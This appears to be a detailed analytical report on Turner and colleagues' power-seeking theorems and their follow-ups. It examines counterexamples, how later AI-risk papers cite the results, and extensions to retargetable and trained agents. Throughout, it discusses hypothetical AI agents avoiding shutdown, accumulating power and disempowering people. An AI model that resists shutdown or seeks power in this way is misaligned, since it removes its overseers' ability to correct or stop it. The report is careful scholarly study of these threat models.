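In version 6 of the paper, Turner and his co-authors wrote that it is "always robustly instrumental and power-seeking" for an agent to choose whatever gives it strictly more control over what happens later. A commenter replied with an environment in which the agent starts in the state with the most POWER, but most reward functions make it optimal to leave at once for a state with less. Turner, who already knew of such cases, conceded that the sentence was poorly worded and said he had taken more care in the new version to emphasise the symmetries that the results require.

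For the new version, the commenter then came up with the example of a car on a one-way street with five positions. The car can only stay where it is or move forward, and the last position represents shutdown. If rewards are independent and uniform and the agent is patient, moving on from the first position is optimal unless that position has the highest reward, so it is optimal for 4/5 of reward functions. But moving on also lowers the agent's POWER from 5/6 (the expected value of the largest of five draws) to 4/5 (the largest of four). So for most reward functions, the optimal first move reduces the agent's POWER.

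Turner thought the example supported him. The car ends up in the last position for only 1/5 of reward functions, so optimal policies do tend to avoid shutdown. His results also require that the final positions open to a car that stays for now not overlap with those open to a car that moves on, and in the example they do overlap. He agreed that the paper did not state this requirement and should. The published paper includes it by describing the fork as a point where each action leads to its own separate set of long-run patterns.

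Both were right, because they were discussing different claims. Optimal policies on this street usually avoid shutdown, but they usually don't choose the action with more POWER. Summarizing both claims as "optimal policies seek power" obscures this difference.

Another objection concerned how a modeller describes states. Suppose a machine first chooses whether to shut down and, if it stays on, presses button A or B. There are three final states, so shutdown is best in a third of the arrangements of any three different rewards. Now suppose a log records every choice, including button presses that have no effect because the machine is off. There are then four final states: off then A, off then B, on then A, and on then B. Shutdown leads to two of them, so it is best in half of the arrangements of any four different rewards, although the machine's powers have not changed.

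Turner agreed that there is no such majority in an environment with a complete log, but argued that the log is artificial because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been blown up, which no security camera could do. The commenter answered that a physical log isn't necessary if someone could work out all the past actions from the present state, and thought this plausible in complex environments that resemble the real world.

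Turner also replied that the goals people want to give an AI are highly structured. Few people care which dead button a machine presses, and if a reward function ignores the log, the original three-way comparison applies again. He therefore still expected to see instrumental convergence in practice. This is reasonable, but it depends on which goals designers choose, which the theorems don't cover. A sceptic can likewise argue that designers will try to choose goals compatible with shutdown.

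The two also disagreed about how often the symmetries occur. The commenter pointed out that if even one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, the player can't be certain of reaching any particular "game over" screen, so Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply. Turner listed his examples, including Pac-Man, noughts and crosses, a room containing a vase, and SafeLife, a collection of game-like environments for testing AI safety methods. He thought these were enough to support "speculation" that most relevant environments have the right symmetries. In the abstract, Turner and colleagues make the more modest claim that the symmetries exist in "many" environments in which the agent can be shut down or destroyed.

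In version 7, Turner and his co-authors suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase. The commenter noted that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, swapping "broken" and "intact" gives another that favours a broken one. Turner replied that he had underspecified the claim. An agent that leaves the vase alone for now can still break it later, so most optimal policies won't break it *immediately*, though they may well do so eventually. This exchange led to the narrower wording in the published paper.

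The commenter also advised against citing the paper as a formal proof of a core argument in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). The title could give that impression, and an influential critic of AI safety arguments had apparently already taken an earlier version to formalise the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner agreed with the advice but thought it had been useful for the earlier paper and was no longer worth repeating. He said the newer paper was hedged more carefully than most other work he could recall, and that "at some point, you're hedging too much".

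### Cautious and bold sentences

Turner had a point about the hedging. The discussion at the end of the mid-2021 text has many qualifications, but also some much bolder statements about the same subjects.

| Subject | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | The results "do not mathematically *prove*" that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power | Optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible" |
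| Harm to others | "We do not yet formally understand" if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents | A conjecture that optimal policies accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment" |
| Scope | The results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs | "We expect the key conclusions to generalize" |
| The real world | Optimal policies for Pac-Man don't seek power in the real world | The results "suggest" that optimal policies for real-world environments do |
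| Designers' goals | Designers usually try to specify a good reward function | It may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking |

Most of the bold statements are labelled as conjectures or worded with "expect" or "suggest", which shows that they go beyond what was proved. The exception is the sentence about deactivation. Turner and his co-authors ask the reader to imagine that designers control an intelligent real-world agent and want to switch it off because it has begun to misbehave. They first say that their results suggest this "might not work". The next sentence uses "would generally stop us", qualified only by "if physically possible".

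The sentence is still about an optimal agent, strictly one that maximises average reward. (The mid-2021 text uses "Blackwell optimal", for policies that are optimal in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where the later text uses "average-optimal".) But "generally" now replaces a count of rearranged reward functions, and "us" implies that the agent is in the real world, which nobody has shown to have the required symmetries. Replacing "average-optimal agents" with "advanced AI" would make the sentence a false report of the theorem.

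The title carries a similar risk. It refers to optimal policies rather than AI systems, and "tend" allows for exceptions. But the title leaves out the symmetries, and the paper's appendix describes an environment where the title's claim is false. A newcomer may also read the technical term "optimal" as "very good" and assume that the theorem applies more closely to AI systems as they improve.

Turner and colleagues' abstract begins with a dispute over whether *intelligent* agents would seek resources and power, then offers results about *optimal* policies to clarify it. It doesn't mention that learned policies are rarely optimal. That warning is in the introduction and the conclusion, so someone who read only the title and abstract could easily drop the optimality condition by accident. Presenting the paper as a proof about future AI requires overlooking more, since the conclusion explicitly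 denies that it is one.

### The revision of January 2023

The denial was already in the paper in 2021, two years before Turner turned against much of this work. The LessWrong commenter quoted it that year, together with the warning that "many real-world tasks are partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal". Turner and his co-authors kept both sentences when they later revised the conclusion, but toned down some of the language around them, changing "maximizing control over the environment" to "seeking control", for example. Anyone who cited version 7 or a later one as a proof about superintelligent AI could therefore have found the correction in the paper itself.

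The abstracts of the NeurIPS version and of arXiv version 10, from January 2023, differ in only one phrase. In the NeurIPS abstract, agents might seek power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them", and in the arXiv abstract, in pursuit of "their objectives". The difference doesn't affect the theorems, which hold wherever the reward function comes from. But "their objectives" makes it a little easier to forget that the modeller supplies the reward function, and that a trained system need not have adopted it as a goal.

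A note on the paper's arXiv page adds a stronger warning that optimal policies can differ in kind from learned ones. Readers of the older caveat, that learned policies are "rarely optimal", could still assume that learned policies are nearly optimal and so behave in nearly the same way. If the two differ in kind, a system could become much more capable without becoming more like the policies in the theorems.

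Turner did not always repeat the conditions himself. In the abstract of their follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), he and Tadepalli summarized the earlier result as showing that in fully observable environments, "most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power". This summary omits the symmetries. The one-way street is fully observable, but most reward functions there have no optimal policy that begins by preserving POWER. Their warning about trained agents follows in the next sentence, so a reader of both is unlikely to mistake the result for a proof about trained systems.

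### A test for citations

Careful authors can drop a condition when they summarise their own theorem, so a fair test has to separate ordinary simplification from claims that the paper does not support. From here on, this report uses a new test that neither Turner nor his critics proposed. It consists of five questions about any passage that cites the power-seeking theorems.

1. Whose behaviour does the passage describe? The theorems cover optimal policies, not trained policies or "AI" in general.
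2. For which goals? They cover "most" reward functions in the sense of orbits, which is neither all goals nor the goals that designers are likely to choose.
3. In what setting? They need a finite, fully observable MDP with the right structure, and the result about shutdown also needs an agent that maximises average reward.
4. What does "power" mean? In the paper it means POWER or a range of available options. Control over people is a further step.
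5. Is the verb "prove" or "suggest", and what is its object? One can say that Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about optimal policies and that it suggests something about AI.

The answers place a citation in one of three groups, each illustrated here by an invented sentence.

- **Accurate.** The writer keeps the claim to optimal policies and to "most" reward functions under stated conditions, or says plainly that they are extrapolating. *"Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open; we suspect, but cannot show, that trained systems will behave similarly."*
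- **Loosened.** The writer drops a condition but doesn't present the theorem as a proof about real AI systems. *"Turner and colleagues showed that optimal agents seek power in most environments."*
- **Overstated.** The writer presents the theorem as proof of what real or future AI systems will do. *"Turner and colleagues proved that advanced AI will resist being shut down."*

A short summary of the theorems can be accurate if the writer gives their conditions nearby. A citation can overstate the theorems without using the word "prove". If someone flatly predicts that AI systems will seek power and cites only the theorems as support, the reader will take them as proof. A citation can be overstated even if the prediction turns out to be true, because the test concerns only what the theorems establish.

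## Early citations in machine learning papers and risk reports, 2021 to 2023

Research texts are a good place to start applying the test because each citation in them usually belongs to a particular sentence. This section discusses six hand-picked texts. Three are well-known works on AI risk that discuss power-seeking at length, though one of them does not cite the theorems. A fourth, found by searching for other texts that cite the theorems, is a guide for AI safety researchers. Turner wrote one of the remaining two and co-wrote the other.

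This selection can show what kinds of citation exist, but not how common each kind is. It is also one-sided, since all the writers think that dangers from advanced AI deserve serious attention. Sceptics and researchers who mention the theorems only in passing may cite them differently. Estimating how common each kind is would require a random sample of the papers that cite the theorems, with several people judging each passage independently.

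### A pointer in a footnote

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) discusses what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation. He hypothesises that if such a system isn't fully aligned, and some of its misbehaviour comes from planning in pursuit of a bad objective, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some physically possible situations. His basic reason is that power is useful for achieving objectives, almost by definition. A footnote to this passage reads "For a formal version of a similar argument, see Turner et al (2019)".

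The word "similar" is well chosen. Carlsmith later spells out the prediction his hypothesis has to support. It has three conditions:

- the system would be planning in pursuit of problematic objectives in some circumstance;
- seeking power in that circumstance would promote those objectives;
- the system's picture of the world puts it in a position to recognise this.

Carlsmith predicts that if all three of his conditions hold, we should expect the system to seek power. The theorems bear only on the condition that gaining power would promote the system's objectives. They show that gaining power would serve most reward functions in a suitable environment, but not whether it would serve the particular objective the system has. The rest of Carlsmith's prediction is about how the system thinks. The theorems require no assumptions about that, because an optimal policy takes the best action by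 definition.

Carlsmith acknowledges the gap. He calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, and gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and plans strategically to send power only to town A, but never considers plans that involve gaining control of anything else. Training might produce such systems, since trainers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see. He suspects this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking something it could notice. But he also lists this part of his argument among the places where he thinks his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

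Carlsmith cites, as evidence about behaviour, an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks and later to lock away the ramps before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith points out that nobody was trying to discourage this and that it isn't clear how much planning was involved. Still, the experiment tested trained policies, which the theorems don't cover.

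This citation is accurate. Turner and his co-authors did formalize a similar argument, as Carlsmith says, and he presents his own hypothesis about real systems as a further claim. He also suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking", and it would describe the theorems better. But the footnote mentions none of the theorems' conditions, and a reader who looks up the 2019 version will find a result that assumes independent, identically distributed rewards.

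### From "optimal policies" to "agents"

The loosest citation in the selection is in an appendix to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to help researchers think about existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The appendix describes eight speculative hazards, the last of which is power-seeking behaviour. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that agents with more power are better able to accomplish their goals, and continue, "Therefore, it has been shown that agents have incentives to acquire and maintain power". They cite only the 2021 paper for this.

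The sentence gives a commonsense claim the authority of a proof by combining "therefore" with "it has been shown", which don't fit together. An incentive that simply follows from the usefulness of power needs no theorem. If the claim does depend on a theorem, the theorem's conditions matter, and the sentence states none of them.

Taken literally, the sentence is also false. An agent with a constant reward function has no incentive to do anything in particular, and an agent that gets its highest reward for shutting down has an incentive to shut down. The theorems are consistent with both cases, because they are only about how many arrangements of the rewards favour each option.

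The citation is loosened, though it comes close to being overstated. "Shown" suggests a proof, and most readers of a guide to AI risk will take "agents" to mean AI systems. But Hendrycks and Mazeika write only that agents have an incentive to gain power, which means that power would serve their goals. That is roughly the half of instrumental convergence that the theorems address. They also file the whole list under "speculative" hazards. The citation would be overstated if they had written that AI agents *will* acquire power.

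They treat another theoretical result in much the same way. In the same appendix, they write that goals such as self-preservation "often emerge" in complex adaptive systems, including many AI agents. For this they cite a mathematical model of an agent with an off-switch, which can't show how often such goals emerge in practice.

Turner's thesis contains a premise that could justify moving from optimal policies to agents. He writes that the chapter on the theorems will "identify optimal policies as a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. The chapter's opening summary keeps both the symmetries and the restriction to average reward, and he leaves learned policies to the next chapter. The thesis thus restates the theorems accurately and gives readers an explicit premise for the larger claim that they can evaluate, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika's sentence includes no such premise.

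Turner's premise has some merit, since more capable agents generally collect more reward, and an agent that collected as much as possible would be following an optimal policy. But an agent can get so close to the maximum that few people would call it unintelligent, and still do the opposite of what an optimal policy does. In the candy game, when $\gamma$ is above 0.6, always taking the candy earns $0.6/\gamma$ times as much as waiting for the hug. At $\gamma = 0.61$ the candy policy earns about 98% of the maximum, even though it gives up the choice between chocolate and a hug.

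At $\gamma = 0.9$ the candy policy gets only two-thirds of the maximum, and a capable agent would presumably wait. So the premise is most plausible where seeking power yields much more reward than the alternatives. The theorems count how many reward functions favour an option, but not by how much, so they can't show which cases those are.

### From "most reward functions" to "many goals"

In the main text of their guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the theorems for a milder claim, that power helps agents pursue their goals more effectively. This is close to the definition of POWER, so the looseness of the citation matters little. They add that people have strong incentives to build agents that can accomplish a broad set of goals, and that "agents tasked with accomplishing many goals" therefore have instrumental incentives to acquire power.

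This claim differs from the theorems, though it sounds similar. Hendrycks and Mazeika have in mind one agent with many goals, whereas the theorems consider many reward functions, each with its own optimal policy that serves a single fixed goal.

In the road map from the 2021 paper's appendix, a traveller who already knows which town is best should go north-east for two-thirds of reward functions, although going north leads to more POWER. Suppose instead that the traveller learns which town is best only after the first move. Going north keeps all three towns within reach, for an average reward of 3/4, while going north-east leaves only two, for an average of 2/3. A traveller patient enough not to mind a detour should now go north.

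An agent that must be ready for whatever task comes next has a more direct reason to seek POWER than an agent with one settled goal, because POWER is exactly the quantity it should care about, as long as the tasks it expects match the distribution used to calculate POWER. This may well be a better argument for worrying about general-purpose AI than the theorems supply. But it relies on the definition of POWER and an assumption about when the agent learns its task, not on the theorems about "most reward functions".

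The shift took a different form in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, where the sentence about the theorems changed as the paper went through several revisions. The first version (Ngo, 2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, would probably come to pursue goals that people don't want. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote that version alone. Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann are co-authors of the version that appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024).

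| Version | What it credits to Turner and his co-authors |
|---|---|
| Ngo, August 2022 | They "formalize the intuitive claim" that seeking power is useful for "a wide range of possible goals" |
| A later version of the preprint | They "show that optimal policies statistically tend to seek power" |
| Ngo and colleagues, conference version | They "prove" that when reward functions are random, optimal policies "statistically tend to move to high-power states" |

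Unlike the later versions, the August 2022 wording is about what is *useful*, which is the part of instrumental convergence that the theorems can support. "Formalize" is also a modest verb. But "a wide range of possible goals" doesn't mention optimal policies or the structure of the environment, so it describes the theorems loosely. The next sentence is about superhuman AGI, which puts the formal result right beside a forecast.

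The later preprint restores "optimal policies", and "statistically" reasonably suggests that the result involves counting. The preprint also defines power as the potential to do well on a wide range of reward functions. It lists useful subgoals, including acquiring resources, getting other agents to cooperate and preserving one's present goals, and describes each as a way for an agent to increase its power. Preserving one's goals doesn't fit this definition, because being able to do well on many reward functions doesn't depend on keeping any particular one. The reward function in the theorems also never changes, so the agent has no need to protect it. The conference version drops the sentence that describes these subgoals as ways to increase power.

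The conference version is the most exact of the three. It refers to optimal policies, identifies the relevant reward functions and gives a broadly correct explanation of "power", but it still has two problems.

Readers may misunderstand "random" and "tend". The 2021 theorems don't assume that anyone draws a reward function at random. If someone does, with independent uniform rewards, "tend to" may mean less than readers expect. In the eight-state environment, going right leads to the most POWER, but for an agent that maximises average reward it is optimal for only 47% of reward functions. That is more than for either going left or shutting down, but a randomly chosen reward function is slightly more likely to favour one of those two than going right.

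The other, more serious problem is that the sentence has no condition on the environment, and without one it isn't true. On the one-way street with five positions, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to give up POWER on the first move. The missing condition matters more here than it did with "formalize", because Ngo and his co-authors write "prove".

Turner and Tadepalli had made the same omission in 2022, when they summarised the earlier result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* without mentioning the symmetries. By the same standard, their self-citation is loosened too. The symmetries are probably the easiest condition to leave out because they are the hardest to state briefly. "Optimal" is one word, while describing the symmetries takes a phrase like "environments in which one set of futures contains a copy of another".

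### A formal result inside a larger argument

Even a careful sentence about the theorems can lend support to a broader claim, depending on where it appears. In the conference version, the sentence is in a subsection headed "Many goals incentivize power-seeking". The introduction to that part of the paper states a stronger conclusion, that policies with broad misaligned goals "will tend to carry out power-seeking behavior". Someone who skims the heading, the conclusion and the word "prove" could easily think the theorems prove that conclusion.

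Several steps separate the theorem from that conclusion, and Ngo himself supplied one of the most important. In the first version, he insists that a policy's goals are distinct from the reward function used to train it. Training shapes the goals, but what the policy pursues depends on the internal representations it has learned. In the theorems, by contrast, the reward function is the goal, because an optimal policy is by definition the best one for that reward function.

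To use the theorems here, one would have to put the learned goal in place of the reward function and then assume three things:

- the policy pursues the learned goal nearly optimally;
- the world has the right structure;
- training doesn't favour the minority of goals for which gaining power is a mistake.

Ngo doubted that the policies of 2022 met even the first assumption. He distinguished policies that pursue goals by comparing the outcomes of possible actions from policies that follow heuristics, which go straight from a situation to an action, and he thought most existing policies relied mainly on heuristics. He expected this to change as developers trained systems to act coherently over longer periods, since it is hard to imagine a system carrying out a sophisticated strategy without in some sense knowing its goal. That forecast about training is plausible, but the theorems neither support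 nor contradict it.

Nor do Ngo and his co-authors think that learned goals resemble a random draw. They describe three ways in which training could produce misaligned goals:

- supervisors may consistently reward the wrong thing, for instance by marking answers that match their own false beliefs as correct;
- a policy may become fixated on the feedback itself, such as the number that a supervisor records;
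- a goal may take hold because it happened to go along with reward in many tasks.

Their example of the last is acquiring resources. Many real tasks require it, so training could reinforce it repeatedly until the system values resources for their own sake. Such a system would gather resources whether or not they help with anything else, and this route to power-seeking needs no theorem. It also weakens the assumption that goals are shuffled at random, because training may favour power-seeking goals in particular. If developers penalise power-seeking effectively, training could just as well make those goals less likely.

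Ngo and colleagues expect misaligned AGI to gain power at humanity's expense, the most alarming part of their case, and they give two reasons. Many kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, and people would probably use whatever power they had to disable or correct a misaligned system, which gives the system a reason to disempower them. They cite work on international relations for the zero-sum point. They rightly don't cite Turner for this part of their case, because the definition of POWER doesn't include other agents. They are more careful here than Turner and his co-authors, who, as Thorstad points out, conjectured "without extended argument" that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

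They also tell readers that this is a position paper. It has a section on "pre-formal conjectures", and the conclusion says that many of its concepts remain abstract or informal. One task they leave for later is a formal analysis of these concepts using Turner and Tadepalli's framework, so they evidently don't think the theorems already cover the case. Although they cite the theorems loosely, their larger argument doesn't overstate what the theorems prove. A reader who sees only one page of the paper may still get the wrong impression.

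### A risk report that does without the theorems

Not every later claim about power-seeking AI goes back to Turner. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, has a whole section on power-seeking, but none of its 147 references is to Turner's work. The section draws heavily on a 2023 essay by Carlsmith.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside first observe that the ability to control one's surroundings helps with good, bad and neutral purposes alike. They then use Russell's coffee example to argue that even a trivial task can make self-preservation worthwhile. Because power and resources are often useful in the same way, they conclude that it is "reasonable to think" more intelligent agents might come to seek them. They expect power-seeking to emerge "sometimes" if nobody pushes against it.

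For that last claim they cite an experiment using a benchmark that measures how AI agents trade off reward against ethical behaviour in text-based games. Ngo and colleagues cite the same study and report that language models fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. The result may not generalise beyond text games, but it is evidence about trained systems.

In the same section, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also say they think that an AI with simple, easily achieved goals might gain little from more control, and that ambitious goals combined with loose supervision are more dangerous. Theorems about "most reward functions" can't express this qualification, because they count every arrangement of rewards in an orbit equally and have no way to mark some as more ambitious. Hendrycks and his coauthors set out their premises at the end of the section and call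 them "plausible but not certain".

The test doesn't apply here because there is no citation to judge. In the earlier guide, from 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that "it has been shown" that agents have incentives to acquire power. A year later, with Woodside, they made much the same case without suggesting that anyone had proved it, and the case was no weaker. Showing that someone has misused the theorems therefore doesn't answer the argument from Carlsmith and Russell, which people can and do make without the theorems.

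### Grouped citations

In all the citations so far, the theorems are attached to an identifiable claim. It is harder to tell which claim they are meant to support when a writer cites several sources together. For example, a writer might state that "Advanced AI systems will tend to seek power" and cite Omohundro, Bostrom and Turner in one bracket. None of the six texts uses exactly this grouping, but it would be natural, since all three wrote about the same idea.

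Omohundro predicted how advanced AI systems would behave, Bostrom argued that certain intermediate goals are widely useful, and Turner and his co-authors proved a result about optimal policies in certain Markov decision processes. The imagined sentence makes a claim as broad as Omohundro's, and many readers will assume that Turner's paper proved it, but none of the cited works proves a claim that broad.

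If a critic objects that the theorem doesn't cover real AI systems, a defender can point to Omohundro, and if the critic objects that Omohundro offered no proof, the defender can point to Turner. Both answers are correct, but together they don't amount to a proof about real AI systems. The test doesn't settle the matter, because it counts a flat prediction as overstated when it cites *only* the theorems, and this sentence also cites other sources. Much then depends on the verb. All three sources can reasonably be cited for "several writers have argued that". "Research has proved that" is harder to support, because only one of the three contains a theorem, and that theorem is about something narrower.

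Grouping citations is harmless when every source supports the whole sentence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), from slightly after this period, cites four works together: Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the 2021 paper, Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, and a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramar. It cites them only to show that a number of "power-seeking theorems" exist, and each of the four is an instance. The same list could not support the sentence "theorems show that trained agents gather resources". Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote about resources, but their agents are exact maximisers. The 2021 paper covers optimal policies, and its definition of POWER doesn't mention resources. Only the two later papers are attempts to go beyond optimal policies.

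Writers can avoid the problem by giving each source its own clause, so that readers can tell which paper supports which claim. Two of the texts above do this. In his thesis, Turner cites Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell for the *hypothesis* that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power, then presents the theorems separately as an attempt to support that hypothesis more firmly. Ngo and colleagues cite nine works in one subsection and keep their contributions distinct. They cite Bostrom for the thesis, Turner and his co-authors for the formal statement, and the two follow-up papers for the extensions, and they describe the experiments on language models in separate sentences.

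## Follow-up theorems and the lead author's change of mind, 2022 to 2024

The 2021 theorems cover optimal policies, which training rarely produces. In two later papers, researchers tried to close that gap. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Krakovna and Kramar considered goals that an agent learns in training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Over the same period, Turner came to believe that he had been modelling the wrong thing.

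### Decision procedures that can be redirected

Suppose Pac-Man has three possible endings. He can die at once to a nearby ghost, or survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. A decision procedure picks one ending and has an adjustable parameter $\theta$, which in this example is a list of three utilities, one for each ending. $p(X \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the procedure picks an ending from the set $X$. The set $A$ contains the ghost ending, and $B$ contains the two fruit endings.

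If the ghost has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, an agent that maximises utility dies. Swap the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, and the agent goes for the cherry. Swap those of the ghost and the apple, and it goes for the apple. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if rearrangements of this kind always redirect it. It is retargetable $n$ times over if, for each orbit, there are $n$ rearrangements that meet three conditions whenever they start from a setting that favours $A$:

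1. every rearranged setting favours $B$;
2. every rearranged setting is one that the procedure accepts;
3. two different rearrangements never lead to the same setting, even from different starting points.

Their main theorem is that, for such a procedure, every orbit satisfies

$$\left|\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') > p(A\mid\theta')\}\right| \;\geq\; n\,\left|\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') < p(A\mid\theta')\}\right|.$$

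The proof works by counting settings. Each setting that favours $A$ yields $n$ settings that favour $B$, and the third condition prevents double counting. "Most" means what it did in 2021, with ties left out, but the majority is now at least $n$ to 1. Turner and Tadepalli thus proved what Turner and colleagues had only conjectured in 2021, that 500 times as many options would give a majority of 500 to 1.

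The procedure doesn't have to maximise anything. The table below shows the chance that Pac-Man survives under four procedures. The minimiser picks the ending with the lowest utility. The Boltzmann chooser picks each ending with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. The satisficer picks at random among the endings with a utility of at least 3.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
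|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |

Under the first three procedures, survival is more likely than death in four arrangements and less likely in two. Turner and Tadepalli's caption for their version of this table gives the same two-thirds majority for the satisficer, but their entries show survival as more likely in only two arrangements and as likely as death in the other four. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because death is not more likely in any arrangement.

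The minimiser picks the ending with the least utility, yet it keeps Pac-Man alive for as many arrangements as the maximiser does. So the theorem can't depend on power being useful for achieving goals, which was the idea behind instrumental convergence. Pac-Man survives because two of the three endings require it. A procedure that always picks the ghost doesn't count as retargetable, but one that ignores $\theta$ and picks an ending at random does, because Pac-Man then survives two times out of three at every setting.

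Two of the old idealisations remain. First, every procedure in the table can reliably bring about whichever ending it picks. Turner and Tadepalli say this of the random procedure, which they compare to driving to a randomly chosen destination, not to turning the steering wheel at random. Second, their proof that such procedures are retargetable still requires a symmetry. The larger set of options must contain $n$ copies of the smaller one, and the rearrangements must leave the full set of options unchanged. When this holds, any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of its options has the tendency.

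### The argument from Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game. At the start the player has five moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose first that $\theta$ gives a reward to each opening move. An agent that takes the move with the highest reward will favour one of the other four moves over "down" by a majority of at least 4 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same majority for a simple learning algorithm that tries the moves, estimates their rewards and settles on the one with the highest estimate. This second result is about a trained policy, though the policy makes only one decision.

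If every opening move except "down" is fatal, the theorem still applies, but it implies that these agents tend to die. If $\theta$ instead rewards the places where the player can end up, an optimal agent tends to go down, because most of those places lie beyond the first trap. So the same theorem implies survival or death depending on whether $\theta$ scores actions or final places. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in their list of limitations. They consider procedures that can be redirected only among actions less worrying but also less useful in practice.

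Their main example is whether the player leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. Many more final screens are possible outside the room than inside it, because the player can visit other rooms and collect more items. A planner that searches every possible sequence of moves and picks the one with the best final screen therefore leaves the room for a large majority of reward functions. The size of the majority is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

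Nobody can run that planner on a realistic problem, so Turner and Tadepalli turn to reinforcement learning algorithms. They make the reward depend only on which items the player holds at the end, with a fixed value for each key, sword, torch and amulet. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to ever leave the first room, so rearranging the items' values can't redirect it. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it nevertheless stays in the first room with a key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values will make it go for the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021, explores much more widely and is probably even easier to redirect.

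They infer from this progression that better training algorithms are more retargetable and will therefore produce stronger tendencies. The first half of the inference is plausible, because developers want algorithms that can learn many tasks. But the sword example also assumes that every item has a positive value. If the items carried penalties, an agent would have no reason to leave the first room, however well it explored, and rearranging the penalties wouldn't change that.

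Turner and Tadepalli explicitly treat the step from the game to real AI as speculative. They suggest that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals that it represents internally, and that different reward functions would instil different goals. If so, they write, advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function. They also state that their results "do not *prove*" that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world, but two paragraphs later they write that the theory "suggests" sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek such power. The 2021 paper contains a similar contrast.

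Citing this paper as proof that AI will seek power overstates its result. Turner and Tadepalli proved that a procedure will choose from a larger set of outcomes at most settings if rearranging its settings can always redirect it to that set. They proved that several idealised choosers and one very simple learner meet this condition. They did not prove that the training of any modern neural network meets it, or show that developers choose settings without regard to the consequences.

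### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar, both at DeepMind, point out that a trained agent may not learn to optimise its training reward, and that training shapes the agent's goals to reflect what the developers want. A count over all possible reward functions doesn't account for these effects of training, so they count only the goals compatible with that training.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" call for the same actions in every training level, so the agent would have earned the same reward with either goal.

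Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's action in each state it visited during training is the best one available. They assume the agent learns a goal chosen uniformly at random from this set. Then they put the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down permanently and the others keep it running.

The proof again swaps rewards. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for shutdown, which the agent collects only once. Let $x$ be another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, with reward $r_x$, and let $V_x$ be the expected number of visits to $x$, with later visits discounted. If the agent can reach $x$ on its second step and stay there, for example, then

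$$V_x = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

Suppose that $V_x$ exceeds 1 and that shutting down is the better choice. Shutdown must then have a higher reward than $x$, since it pays only once. Now swap the two rewards. The agent can collect the higher reward at $x$, and more than once, so staying on is better:

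$$r_{\text{off}}\,V_x \;>\; r_{\text{off}} \;>\; r_x.$$

The agent never visited either state in training, so the swap doesn't change its training rewards, and the new goal is still compatible with training. With $n$ states like $x$, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives a majority of at least $n$ to 1 for avoiding shutdown. If there are ten such states, at least 10/11 of the goals that aren't indifferent favour staying on. More states qualify as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

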